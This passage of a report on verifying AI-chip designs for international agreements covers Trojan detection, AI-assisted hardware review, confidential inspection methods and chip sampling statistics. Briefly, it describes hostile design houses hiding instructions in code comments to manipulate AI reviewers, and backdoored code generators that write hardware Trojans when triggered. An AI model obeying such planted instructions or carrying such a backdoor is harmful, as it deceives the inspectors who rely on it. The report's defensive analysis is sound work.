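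This method suits outside reviewers because they don't need a full account of what the circuit is for. As CCC and SRC note, software researchers can prove, without a specification of the particular program, that a secret input never reaches a public output. Reviewers can also use the method in reverse, by labelling everything the operator controls as untrusted and checking whether any of it can change the licence counter.

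Some legitimate outputs have to depend on secrets. A signed usage report depends on the chip's private key, so the key's label will reach the report even in a chip with no backdoor. Engineers therefore have to exempt the signing circuit from the check, and a backdoor there could go unnoticed. Several common signature schemes need a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone who can predict that number can calculate the private key. A generator like Dual_EC_DRBG might then leak the key through reports that look normal.

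Saha and colleagues list practical limits as well. Many of these tools require engineers to add labels by hand or learn a new design language. A tool that avoids those problems still performs poorly on complex designs, so its users must trade precision against computing time. Saha and colleagues also consider the methods too narrow to detect most kinds of security flaw.

A related technique compares a circuit with itself. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) applies it to accelerators in which one task should have no effect on the next. The software checks whether two copies of the design can produce different results when given the same task after different histories. If they can, the circuit has stored something from earlier tasks, perhaps a count or a sequence of inputs that arms a Trojan. The method covers triggers of any length and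 needs no trusted reference design.

This method might work well for an AI chip's arithmetic blocks. It is less useful for a licence counter, which has to store how much of the allowance the operator has used. It could also miss a Trojan that a single input activates, since both copies would respond to that input in the same way.

### Searching for nearly unused logic

The methods so far depend on a reviewer's idea of what might go wrong. FANCI, short for Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification, instead looks for a trait that many backdoors share. Waksman (2014), in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, explains that a backdoor has to stay inactive during testing, so the circuit that recognises its trigger hardly ever affects anything. FANCI measures this with a "control value", which is the fraction of cases in which one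 wire makes a difference to another:

> control value of wire A on wire B = (number of settings of B's other inputs for which flipping A changes B) ÷ (total number of settings)

Waksman's example is a multiplexer, a common circuit that uses two selection wires to pass on one of four data inputs. Each data input affects the output only when it is selected, which happens a quarter of the time, so its control value is 0.25. A selection wire chooses between two data values, and these differ half the time, so its control value is 0.5. The circuit could also have 64 extra wires that change the output only when together they match a secret key. Flipping one of these wires makes a difference only if the other 63 already match, so its control value is about 1 in 2⁶³, or roughly 10⁻¹⁹.

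FANCI can't check every setting of a large circuit, so it usually samples 32,768 at random. In a sample that size, a key wire will almost certainly have no effect and get a control value of zero. FANCI combines each wire's control values into a single score, for example by taking their mean or median, and flags the lowest-scoring wires for an engineer to examine.

Waksman tested FANCI on 18 designs with planted backdoors from TrustHub, a public collection for comparing detection methods. It flagged at least one wire from every backdoor. It wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of wires in the smallest designs and less than 1 per cent in the others. It finished 54 of the 56 modules in a processor core with no backdoor and raised no false alarms. Waksman estimated that the other two modules would take thousands of hours on one laptop core.

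In a 2013 contest, teams from several countries tried to defeat FANCI. Waksman describes seven backdoors by the three most successful teams. FANCI flagged four, missed two and did not readily detect the last. The other three were active often, so their control values looked ordinary. One of these also had so many registers between its logic gates that FANCI had difficulty following it. Waksman suggests that an attacker might also hide a real backdoor among many harmless circuits that look suspicious, although the extra circuits would take up space and might expose the attacker.

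Waksman argues that ordinary testing should catch backdoors that are frequently active. This is plausible for backdoors that produce wrong results, but a circuit that constantly leaks a little information while computing everything correctly could escape both FANCI and ordinary tests. Information-flow tracking is more likely to find it.

FANCI would also have trouble with the licence checker itself. The last step in checking a signature is often a comparison that succeeds for only one out of an enormous number of possible values, and a secret trigger works the same way. Waksman mentions the top bit of a large counter as another harmless wire that may look suspicious, and a licence counter could well have such a bit. Reviewers should therefore expect many flagged wires in the part of the chip that matters most, and they would have to account for each by hand.

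FANCI is useful for narrowing down a large design, but a clean result is weak evidence that a skilled opponent hasn't tampered with it. An earlier tool looked for logic that stayed unused during the designers' tests. A group that included two of its developers then built malicious circuits that evaded it every time. FANCI can catch those circuits, as Waksman explains, but saboteurs who have a copy of FANCI can run their own design through it and change the design until FANCI flags nothing.

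Reviewers can also search a netlist when a supplier won't provide the source. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) finds that Trojans added to the source leave stable patterns in the structure and signal flow of the resulting gates, and that software can detect these patterns without a known-good chip.

### What AI reviewers add

AI tools can now find real flaws in security hardware. MacDonald and colleagues built a system in which some AI agents propose bugs, another challenges them, and another tries to reproduce the remaining ones in a working test. Each agent receives a short description of what the project needs to protect and from whom. The team ran it on OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenPRoT, open-source "roots of trust", the security components that check what a computer is running. These are probably the existing designs most similar to a guarantee processor.

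Maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs, although some bugs are counted more than once because several scans found them. Most were in firmware, but a scan of 23,500 lines of OpenTitan's hardware source found five, all of which the maintainers confirmed. That scan cost about $146. Each of the five came with a test that reproduces the flaw in simulation. Such tests would be valuable between parties that distrust each other, because one side could run the other's tests itself.

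The system often misses bugs. MacDonald and colleagues also tried it on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's firmware that the maintainers had fixed after the AI models' training data ended. It found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. In a separate trial, five scans of the same code with one model found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a design is clean, and reviewers should repeat the scan with several models.

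Models may also detect a flaw but fail to locate it. *SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted 413 flaws in open-source hardware designs and tested nine models. Detection rates, measured on both flawed and unaltered designs, ranged from 33 to 91 per cent depending on the model and on whether it could consult a catalogue of known weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate but scored less than 5 out of 100 for identifying the affected lines in the same test. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score for detecting, locating and repairing flaws, at 59.83 out of 100. An inspector needs the location because a design house can't respond to a claim that its design has a flaw somewhere.

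Those experiments mostly concern mistakes, or flaws that resemble them. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers deliberate Trojans and reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 for deciding whether a module contains one, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The test was much easier than a real inspection. GPT-4.1 wrote the Trojans, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise patterns in that model's code. The modules averaged only about 110 lines, and around 80 per cent of the designs contained a Trojan. A real chip might have one Trojan among thousands of modules, and then even a low rate of false alarms would produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

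AI can also help with formal proof. Tashdid and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify which known types of weakness applied to three competition designs with planted bugs, and then to write properties for formal verification software to check. GPT-5 identified 39 of 48 weaknesses and wrote correct properties for 33 of those. Reviewers need to trust the AI less because a conventional tool does the proof, but they still have to read each property to make sure it means what they intended.

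A treaty review would be harder than any of these experiments. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code doesn't try to manipulate the AI reviewer, for instance through instructions hidden in comments, but a hostile design house might try this. Removing the comments would help, but it would also remove information that a reviewer needs. Saboteurs could also test and revise their backdoor until no publicly available model detected it. Each party should therefore keep some of its review tools secret, and scan the approved design again as better models appear.

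AI code generators have also created a new way for backdoors to get into a design. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) considers generators that someone has corrupted to write Trojans into hardware code when a request contains particular wording. The engineer making the request may not know that the generator is corrupted. Reviewers should ask which AI tools the design house used, just as they would about its other software and suppliers.

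### Connecting the reviewed source to the layout

Most of this review concerns the source design, but the foundry receives a layout. If no one checks that the two match, a design house could show reviewers a clean source and send the foundry a layout of a different design.

Equivalence checking tests whether the netlist behaves the same way as the source. The software pairs each register in one version with its counterpart in the other, compares the logic that feeds each pair, and searches for any input that would make the results differ. If none exists, the two versions behave the same way. CCC and SRC report that chip companies already use such methods. Some check each translation step separately, while others compare versions several steps apart, which gives greater assurance because it can rule out errors in the translation itself.

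Comparing the netlist with the source would also expose many circuits added by a compromised design tool, provided that the checking software was not compromised too. The reviewers should therefore use a checker from a different supplier, or each run their own. Engineers usually add test circuits after writing the source, and they set the checker to assume that test mode is off because the two versions would otherwise appear to differ. The checker could then miss a backdoor that works through the test port, so reviewers should examine the netlist again with test mode on.

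The next step is a layout-versus-schematic check. Software identifies the transistors and connections formed by the shapes in the layout, then compares the resulting circuit with the netlist. An extra transistor or a rerouted wire should show up as a mismatch. Engineers sometimes leave the contents of standard cells and purchased memory blocks out of this check, assuming that the suppliers have already checked them. Treaty reviewers would need those contents too, because a change inside one standard cell could affect every place where the chip uses it.

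Once the layout passes, the parties can use a cryptographic hash to identify it. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one wire in the layout would give a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Each party can compute and sign the hash without publishing the layout. An inspector can later hash the foundry's copy to confirm that the foundry received the approved file. The parties should also record hashes of the source, netlist, cell library, firmware and tool settings, so that another team can repeat every step.

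The hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the file is free of backdoors or that the foundry used it. Foundries also have legitimate reasons to depart from the file. CCC and SRC note that foundries may revise a layout to make it manufacturable, generally in consultation with the designers but possibly without their knowledge. The agreement should therefore require approval and a new hash for any revision to the circuit, even a small repair shortly before production. Inspectors need to examine the chips to find out what the foundry made.

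### Three routes to a trusted design

A design is easier to review if it was made to be reviewed. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to get a design for a guarantee processor and its enclosure that rival countries could trust.

Adapting an existing design would probably be quickest. But Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security circuits are often closely tied to the rest of their maker's technology. Companies also design them for less serious threats and in a hurry to reach the market. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which governments could fund to a higher standard. Any country can read these designs, but AI agents have found bugs in such projects, which shows that a public design can still contain serious flaws. A sufficiently suspicious government might also refuse any design its own engineers didn't work on.

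In a joint design, engineers from each side would start from scratch and justify their choices to one another at each step. Someone could object to an unexplained constant before the rest of the design came to depend on it. This would take longer, and a new design could have accidental flaws of the kind that years of use would have revealed in an older one. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the tamper-proof enclosure. Physical defences are less well understood than digital logic and harder to verify by formal proof.

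If the countries can't cooperate that closely, each rival bloc could design and make its own security processor to a common specification, and the device would lock unless the two processors gave matching outputs. An attacker would have to corrupt both processors to run an AI chip without a licence. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed that the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra processor might raise the security overhead from, say, 5 per cent of the cost to 10 per cent. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. One bloc's enclosure could perhaps be placed inside the other's to make this possible.

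However, pairing would let either bloc disable the device by making its own processor's output differ from the other's. A country that mainly fears remote shutdown might be better off with one processor that it had reviewed thoroughly. Pairing also does little against leaks, since one processor could reveal a secret through a channel that the comparison doesn't cover. And if the common specification contained a flaw like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, both processors would have it.

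Aarne and Petrie expect that different parts will need different approaches. One reasonable combination is to adapt an open-source design for the guarantee processor's logic, design the enclosure jointly, and reserve pairing for cases where the parties can't accept a single processor. None of these approaches is realistic for the AI chip, which is far larger and contains its maker's most valuable secrets. This is a good reason to put as much of the mechanism as possible into the smaller processor, though reviewers would still have to check that the AI chip can't bypass the mechanism.

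## Reviewing a design without leaking it

To rule out a bypass on the AI chip, inspectors would have to see parts of its design, and some inspectors would come from a rival country. Hoag (2024) points out in *Left of Fab* that the theft of a chip design is irreversible and leaves the owner little recourse.

### What a review exposes

A chip design contains information that belongs to several companies, and each has something different to lose.

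| What inspectors might see | Who could suffer from a leak |
|---|---|
| Source design | The design house, whose rivals could save years of work, and its government if the chip gives the country a strategic lead |
| Layout and standard cells | The foundry, because they reveal details of its manufacturing process |
| Licensed blocks | The suppliers, which live on licence fees, and the design house, which may have promised to keep the blocks secret |
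| Factory tests and debugging commands | Owners of the chips, because attackers could use them to get inside |
| Unrepaired flaws | Anyone who uses the chip, including people in countries outside the agreement |

A layout shows the size and spacing of every transistor and wire, so an expert could learn a good deal about the foundry's process from it. Foundries share this kind of information with customers under confidentiality agreements. Nvidia would therefore need TSMC's agreement to show inspectors the layout of an H100.

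Suppliers of licensed blocks would also have to agree. They often encrypt their blocks under the IEEE 1735 standard, which lets design tools process a block without showing it to the engineer. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that exposed weaknesses in how commercial tools apply this standard. The encryption may therefore prevent an honest inspector from reading a block that a thief could still read.

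Information can also leak to the supplier of a design. Liu and colleagues note that a supplier who sees a buyer's requirements can guess what the buyer is planning and raise the price. A design house that knew exactly which properties the inspectors would check could add a backdoor that those checks don't cover.

Flaws are the hardest secret to protect, because finding them is the inspectors' job. If inspectors discovered a test port that anyone could unlock, their government might prefer to keep quiet and use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, says that most high-performance chips appear to have had no outside "red teaming", in which experts try to break in, and that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of AI chips. So a first review would probably turn up flaws that nobody could repair quickly. Reviewing a design before tape-out would be safer,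 because the design house could still correct it and nobody would own a vulnerable chip yet.

Even if every company consented, the law might forbid the review. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even in an office in California. Taiwan also restricts transfers of its advanced manufacturing technology. The agreement would need an explicit exemption for inspectors, and each government would have to write it into its own law.

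### Who sees what

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses the secrecy of chip designs in one sentence, which says that the paper's small group of experts from each country might work under strong information security. It doesn't specify where the experts would work or how much of the design they would see. The main options are below, and the parties could combine them.

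| Arrangement | What inspectors see | What could leak | What could stay hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of experts from each country | The whole design, or agreed parts | Whatever the experts remember or smuggle out | Flaws that a small team has no time to find |
| Reading room with isolated computers | Files on a machine that never leaves the site | Ideas, but few files | Anything that a dishonest host removes from the files or the display |
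| Neutral third party | A verdict; only the third party sees the design | Many companies' secrets at once, if someone breaks into the third party | Mistakes or corruption behind the verdict |
| Security component alone | The guarantee processor or licence block | Little of commercial value | A bypass elsewhere on the chip |
| Open design | Everything in the published files | Nothing further, but attackers can study it too | Cell contents, factory settings and keys outside the published files |

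American patent courts already use something like a reading room. The company that owns the source code puts it on a computer with no internet connection, where the other side's experts may read it and print a limited number of pages. This protects files well, since a full chip layout can run to hundreds of gigabytes, far too much to memorise, but it protects ideas much less well. An expert who learns how a rival's chip schedules its memory accesses can explain it at home in an afternoon. Courts can punish an expert who does so, but a treaty inspector might have diplomatic immunity and a government that wants the information.

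Both sides would also have to trust the computer used for the review. The host could supply one whose review software is rigged to report no problems, or the inspectors could bring one with a hidden transmitter. One solution is for both sides to approve several identical machines. The inspectors pick one at random for the review and another to take home and dismantle. After the review, the host keeps the machine that held the design and destroys its storage.

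The neutral authorities that Ilhan and colleagues favour would be hard to find. Both Washington and Beijing would have to consider the body neutral, and it would need engineers who understand leading AI chips, most of whom have worked for the companies involved. A neutral body is most useful for tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as checking that the layout is equivalent to the approved netlist. Its staff could do this without reading much of the design, and inspectors could test them by slipping in practice designs with known alterations.

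Realistic access depends on how sensitive the information is. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a verification scheme might be reasonable for data about road traffic but impractical for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola. An AI chip contains information of both kinds. The designers could publish the full design of the guarantee processor, because it is useful only if people trust it. Experts could review the designs of the AI chip's test ports, clock controls and other routes to the licence counter in an isolated room, and leave the arithmetic units to automated checks. The weak point is deciding which circuits can reach the licence counter, so the inspectors would have to trace those connections themselves instead of accepting the design house's list.

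### Sealing a design and opening it in stages

The parties can also spread disclosure over time. Suppose a design house will show its licence block now but wants to keep the rest secret until the other side has opened a design of its own. The inspectors would worry that the design house might change the hidden parts in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by fixing the hidden parts without revealing them, like sealing a document in an envelope.

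Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a scheme of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of talks, while North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once and reveal one site at a time:

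1. North Korea lays a grid over a map of the country. Squares roughly a mile across give 151,200 entries. For every square it records what is there, even if the answer is nothing.
2. It adds two random numbers to each record and hashes the result. North Korea chooses one number, which stops the inspectors from guessing a record and hashing the guess to see if it matches. The inspectors supply the other, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it.
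3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash remains. It publishes that top hash, which can be as short as 256 bits. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. To open a square, it reveals the record, the random numbers and the neighbouring hash at each of the tree's 18 levels. The inspectors recompute the top hash. If it matches, the record was in the original declaration, and they have learned nothing about any other square.

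A record can also have layers. The outer layer might give the type of site and contain the hash of an inner layer, which lists the warheads and missiles. North Korea would reveal the inner layer only shortly before an inspection. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the square, and North Korea would have to prove what it had recorded there. If the site was missing from the declaration, that would trigger a special inspection.

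The scheme would suit chips well because a layout is also a map. Dividing the H100's 814-square-millimetre die into squares a tenth of a millimetre wide would give 81,400 records and a tree of 17 levels. The outer layer of each record could name the block and its supplier, and the inner layer could hold the layout. If inspectors later saw something odd in one part of a sampled chip, they could ask the design house to open only the records for that part.

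A design house can commit to a layout with a backdoor as easily as to a clean one. Philippe and colleagues rely on physical inspections to show that a state's nuclear declaration is true, and they note that confidence would grow faster if inspectors chose the sites at random. The inspected state may prefer to choose the sites itself, starting with those already known. A design house would be similarly tempted to open only harmless squares of the layout. Unlike most nuclear sites, the squares are also wired together, so a bypass could begin in an open square and end in a sealed one. Inspectors would therefore need the right to follow any wire that leaves the licence block.

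The commitment is also only as secure as the hash function. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, and a cheat would need to do the same with two chip layouts to swap one for the other. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side propose a hash function and combining them so that the commitment holds if either one is secure.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies sealed declarations to individual warheads, and a state opens a declaration only when challenged. It also draws on two other inventions of the 1980s, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation, which could let inspectors learn something about a sealed design without opening it.

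### Proving something about a secret circuit

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. For a chip, the most useful statement to prove might be that a secret circuit the design house has committed to behaves exactly like a public specification. With such a proof for a licence checker, the design house could show that no secret input makes the circuit depart from its specification, without revealing how it built the circuit.

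*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents a system that lets a design house prove that a small secret circuit matches a public specification without revealing the circuit. The design house first commits to its circuit. It then models the circuit and the specification receiving the same inputs, with an added output that is 1 whenever the two disagree. Ordinary software proves that this output can never be 1 by assuming that it is and deriving a contradiction through a long chain of small logical steps. The design house commits to every step, and the inspector checks each one through random challenges that don't reveal its content.

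A cheat could try to commit to a "circuit" that contradicts itself, because a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The system therefore also includes a proof that the secret part is consistent. The system assumes that either side may cheat. The inspector learns the number of gates and the length of the proof, but not the circuit.

Shen and colleagues tested 37 circuits. The proof for the S-box of the AES cipher, a lookup table that turns 8 bits into 8 other bits, took 83 minutes, or 29 with an optimisation that reveals slightly more about the proof's structure. The proof for a 4-bit multiplier took 53 seconds, for a 5-bit multiplier 7 minutes, and for a 6-bit multiplier 69 minutes. Each added bit multiplied the time by eight to ten, and at that rate an 8-bit multiplier would take three to five days. Multipliers are known to be especially hard, but proofs for larger circuits of other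 kinds also ran out of memory or time.

The S-box circuit has perhaps 200 gates, whereas an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The system also handles only combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on the current inputs. A licence counter must store its last value, so the system doesn't yet cover it. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing a design at its registers and proving each piece separately, as conventional equivalence checkers do for large chips.

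Liu and colleagues use a different method that also hides the inspector's question. The supplier enters the circuit, the buyer enters a property to check, and their computers jointly search for a violation while exchanging only scrambled data. One test, close to what a treaty inspector would want to know, checked whether any wrong input could get past the password check on a debugging port. Searching only four clock cycles of the 531-line design took four days. A memory controller of 1,786 lines took 37 days, compared with 38 seconds for the same search without secrecy. When the supplier first removed all the logic that couldn't affect the signal in question, the time fell to five minutes.

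That shortcut requires the buyer to reveal which signal it is asking about, and the supplier does the cutting. The method also assumes that both sides follow the rules, so it wouldn't stop a supplier from entering a clean circuit in place of the real one. For rival states, this is a more serious weakness than the method's slowness.

Even a fast and cheat-proof version would only prove something about a description of the circuit. Somebody would still have to check that the description matches the layout and that the layout matches the silicon. In the next few years, such proofs might be practical for a few small and sensitive blocks, such as a supplier's encryption circuit, but they are not a substitute for letting people read the parts of the chip that matter most.

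### Britain's Huawei centre

In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. The centre is probably the closest precedent for reviewing a foreign company's technology in confidence. Huawei owned it, but the British government vetted the staff. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the work programme. Nearly all staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and newcomers worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. In 2019 the centre's staff of about 40 completed 42 product evaluations, according to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

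*UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (Dark Reading, 2019) reports that the centre's Oversight Board criticised "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*. A year later, it still offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The reviewers had years of access to the source code and documented many weaknesses in detail, but they did not establish that the equipment was safe.

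The centre also had trouble showing that the code it reviewed was the code in use. Telephone exchanges run a binary, the machine-readable version that a compiler produces from source code. Compiling the same source twice can give different binaries, because the compiler may insert the date or folder names. Unless the company controls these details, a reviewer can't tell a harmless difference from a hidden change. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, says the security flaws are typical of the industry, but notes that the board faulted Huawei for not providing reproducible binaries. The NCSC wanted every product in Britain to have repeatable builds, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The centre wrote five reports on the problem in 2019, and its board was still recording "progress"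 in 2021, more than ten years after the centre opened.

An AI agreement should therefore require, before the review starts, that the chip's layout can be reproduced from its source. The last step, checking the manufactured chip against that layout, will be harder than the equivalent step was for Huawei, because the centre could recompile a program with little effort, but inspectors can't have a second foundry print the same chip for comparison.

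The centre's independence also needed constant attention, and Ernst & Young audited it every year. In the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. It also described managing the effects of the US Entity Listing, which restricts exports to Huawei. Treaty inspectors would need the right to choose what they analyse, regardless of commercial contracts or sanctions.

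Outsiders may still doubt the reviewers' motives. Shape of Code's blog post *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) raises the possibility that the centre's real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ could use for spying. Its only evidence is the staff's high security clearance. Still, a reviewer who answers to an intelligence agency will attract that suspicion, and rival governments would have more reason for it than a blogger.

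An important difference from an AI agreement is that Britain was a customer, and Huawei accepted the centre because it wanted to sell there. If Britain was dissatisfied, it could buy from someone else. In July 2020, after new US sanctions threatened Huawei's chip supply, Britain ordered operators to remove the company from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Parties to an AI agreement would be inspecting each other, and neither could settle a disagreement by changing supplier.

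### Smart-card certification

Makers of the chips in bank cards and passports routinely show their designs to outsiders. Under an international standard called Common Criteria, the manufacturer pays an approved private laboratory, which studies the design documents, visits the development and manufacturing sites, and attacks samples of the chip. A government body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Other countries that have signed a recognition agreement accept the certificate without seeing the design. The public gets a summary of what the laboratory tested.

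This is a working example of a third party protecting secrets while many governments rely on its verdict. But even a competent laboratory can miss a serious flaw. In 2024 NinjaLab, a French security company, showed how someone with physical access could extract private keys from widely used Infineon security chips. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the scheme's highest levels.

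Reviewing an AI chip would take much more work than reviewing a smart-card chip. Anagnostopoulos's *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a student essay from 2013–14, describes smart-card chips of about 10 square millimetres, made with a 90-nanometre process. An H100 die has about 80 times the area and far smaller transistors, so the smart-card model suits a guarantee processor better. The laboratories also mainly look for ways that an outsider could attack an honest manufacturer's chip. In an AI agreement, the manufacturer or its government may be the attacker, and inspectors couldn't rely on a laboratory that the manufacturer had chosen and paid.

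### What arms control can lend

Nuclear inspectors have worked close to secrets for decades. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker concludes that secrecy concerns could be manageable for AI chips too, if engineers first develop hardware inspection methods that protect private information. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles. An AI agreement could similarly start with a guarantee processor, or with an older chip whose secrets have lost most of their value.

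One technique worth borrowing for protecting secrets is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The host may cover equipment or switch off computer screens before inspectors enter a room, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden items do not violate the treaty. For a chip, the host might black out a supplier's block of the design and offer a zero-knowledge proof about it. Without such a substitute, managed access would work poorly for chips, because a dishonest host would put the backdoor in the part it covered.

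Another approach is the information barrier. In the late 1990s, American and Russian scientists worked on sealed instruments that measure a container's radiation and show only a green or red light, indicating, for example, whether it holds more than a set amount of plutonium. The host knows that the inspectors will see nothing else. A computer could similarly show only whether a chip's layout matches an approved netlist.

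Unlike plutonium, a backdoor has no known signature, so nobody can build an instrument that shows a green light for "no hidden functions" or write that as a property for software to prove. Baker notes that inspections of US and Soviet weapons mostly involved simple measurement. Reviewing a design takes judgement, so reviewers need to see the design.

### Making the procedure public

The rules for inspecting a design can be public even if the design has to stay secret. Aarne and Petrie argue that the parties should publish their procedures for overseeing production, pay people who find weaknesses in them, and authorise groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. The same reasoning applies to design review. The Huawei centre's board published its full analysis of the centre's work for 2019 and 2020, with no confidential annex, while Huawei's source code stayed closed.

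Aarne and Petrie argue that although a published procedure could show a cheat what to avoid, the most important potential cheats are the participating states, which would know the procedure anyway. Secrecy would mainly keep out independent critics who might notice a weakness before a cheat used it.

This is convincing for the rules that all parties must know, such as who may enter the reading room, how inspectors choose what to open and who receives their findings. It doesn't apply to information that one party can keep from another. If a design house knew in advance which squares of its layout the inspectors would open, or had a copy of their private review software, it could design a backdoor to escape the review. The parties should publish how they make random choices but keep each result secret until the design house has committed to its files.

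## Drawing chips at random

Once the parties have approved a layout and recorded its hash, inspectors can check the chips that the foundry made from it. The most thorough way to examine a chip is to strip and photograph it layer by layer, which destroys it. *SCARF* (2024), a paper on Trojans added during manufacturing, notes that this limits inspectors to random samples, since they can't destroy a whole production lot. How many chips they need to sample depends mainly on how many the offender altered.

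### Altering every chip or only some

If the foundry alters its only mask set, every chip it prints has the change. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on circuits that check themselves for Trojans, says that destroying a few chips is then enough to detect it. In theory, one chip would be enough if the test can reveal the change. Inspectors would take several only in case they damaged one or misread an image.

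A careful attacker would alter only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a foundry that makes smart cards for bank logins and prints a small share of them from a separate mask. The extra mask is worth its cost if a few altered cards can bring in enough money. The foundry doesn't have to keep track of which cards it altered, because a built-in trigger can later activate all of them at once. If the bank destroyed a few cards to inspect them and found nothing, it would have only weak evidence that the rest were unaltered.

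Inspectors can't tell from a finished chip how many mask sets the foundry used, and a foundry may legitimately own several identical sets for a popular product. Unless inspectors control the masks, they should assume an offender could have altered only some of the sets.

### The chance of finding an altered chip

Suppose a shipment contains N chips, of which D are altered, and inspectors draw n chips at random without putting any back. The chance that the first chip is sound is (N − D)/N. If it is, N − 1 chips remain and N − D − 1 of them are sound, so the chance that the next one is sound too is (N − D − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying n of these fractions gives the chance of drawing no altered chip at all. The detection probability is the rest:

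> detection probability = 1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

If 2 of 10 chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of 3 includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or 53 per cent.

In a large shipment, taking out a few chips hardly changes the proportions. Every fraction is then close to 1 − f, where f is the altered fraction D/N, and the formula becomes:

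> detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, the sample size n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − f), or roughly 3/f, where f is the fraction of chips that were altered. The table gives sample sizes for a shipment of a million chips, assuming the test detects every altered chip in the sample.

| Altered chips in a million | Altered fraction | Chips to draw for 95% detection |
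|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 2,995 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 29,500 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 950,000 |

The last two rows need the exact formula because the sample is no longer a tiny part of the shipment. For 100 altered chips, the approximation would give a sample of about 29,960 instead of 29,500. Destroying 29,500 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost nearly $900 million. Testing the earlier sample claim, with 800 altered chips among 100,000, would take only about 370 chips if the test were perfect.

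When there are few altered chips, it is easier to think about the share of the shipment that inspectors sample. If they sample a share s, each altered chip has a chance s of ending up in the sample, so:

> detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − s)^D

This version shows that the share of a batch inspectors must destroy depends on the number of altered chips, not their percentage. *TPAD* compares two batches in which the offender has altered 0.05 per cent of the chips, which is 50 chips in a batch of 100,000 and 5 in a batch of 10,000. For a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to destroy about 9 per cent of the larger batch but about 60 per cent of the smaller one. (The paper's own figures, 8 and 58 per cent, are slightly too low.)

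Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the example of a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched fuel, the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. This amount corresponds to the 800 chips in the sample claim. To get that much, someone would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Inspectors need to measure 5 assemblies for a 50 per cent chance of catching this. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* (Krieger and Burr) compares the agency's approximate formula with the exact one and finds that the exact one saves at most three samples.

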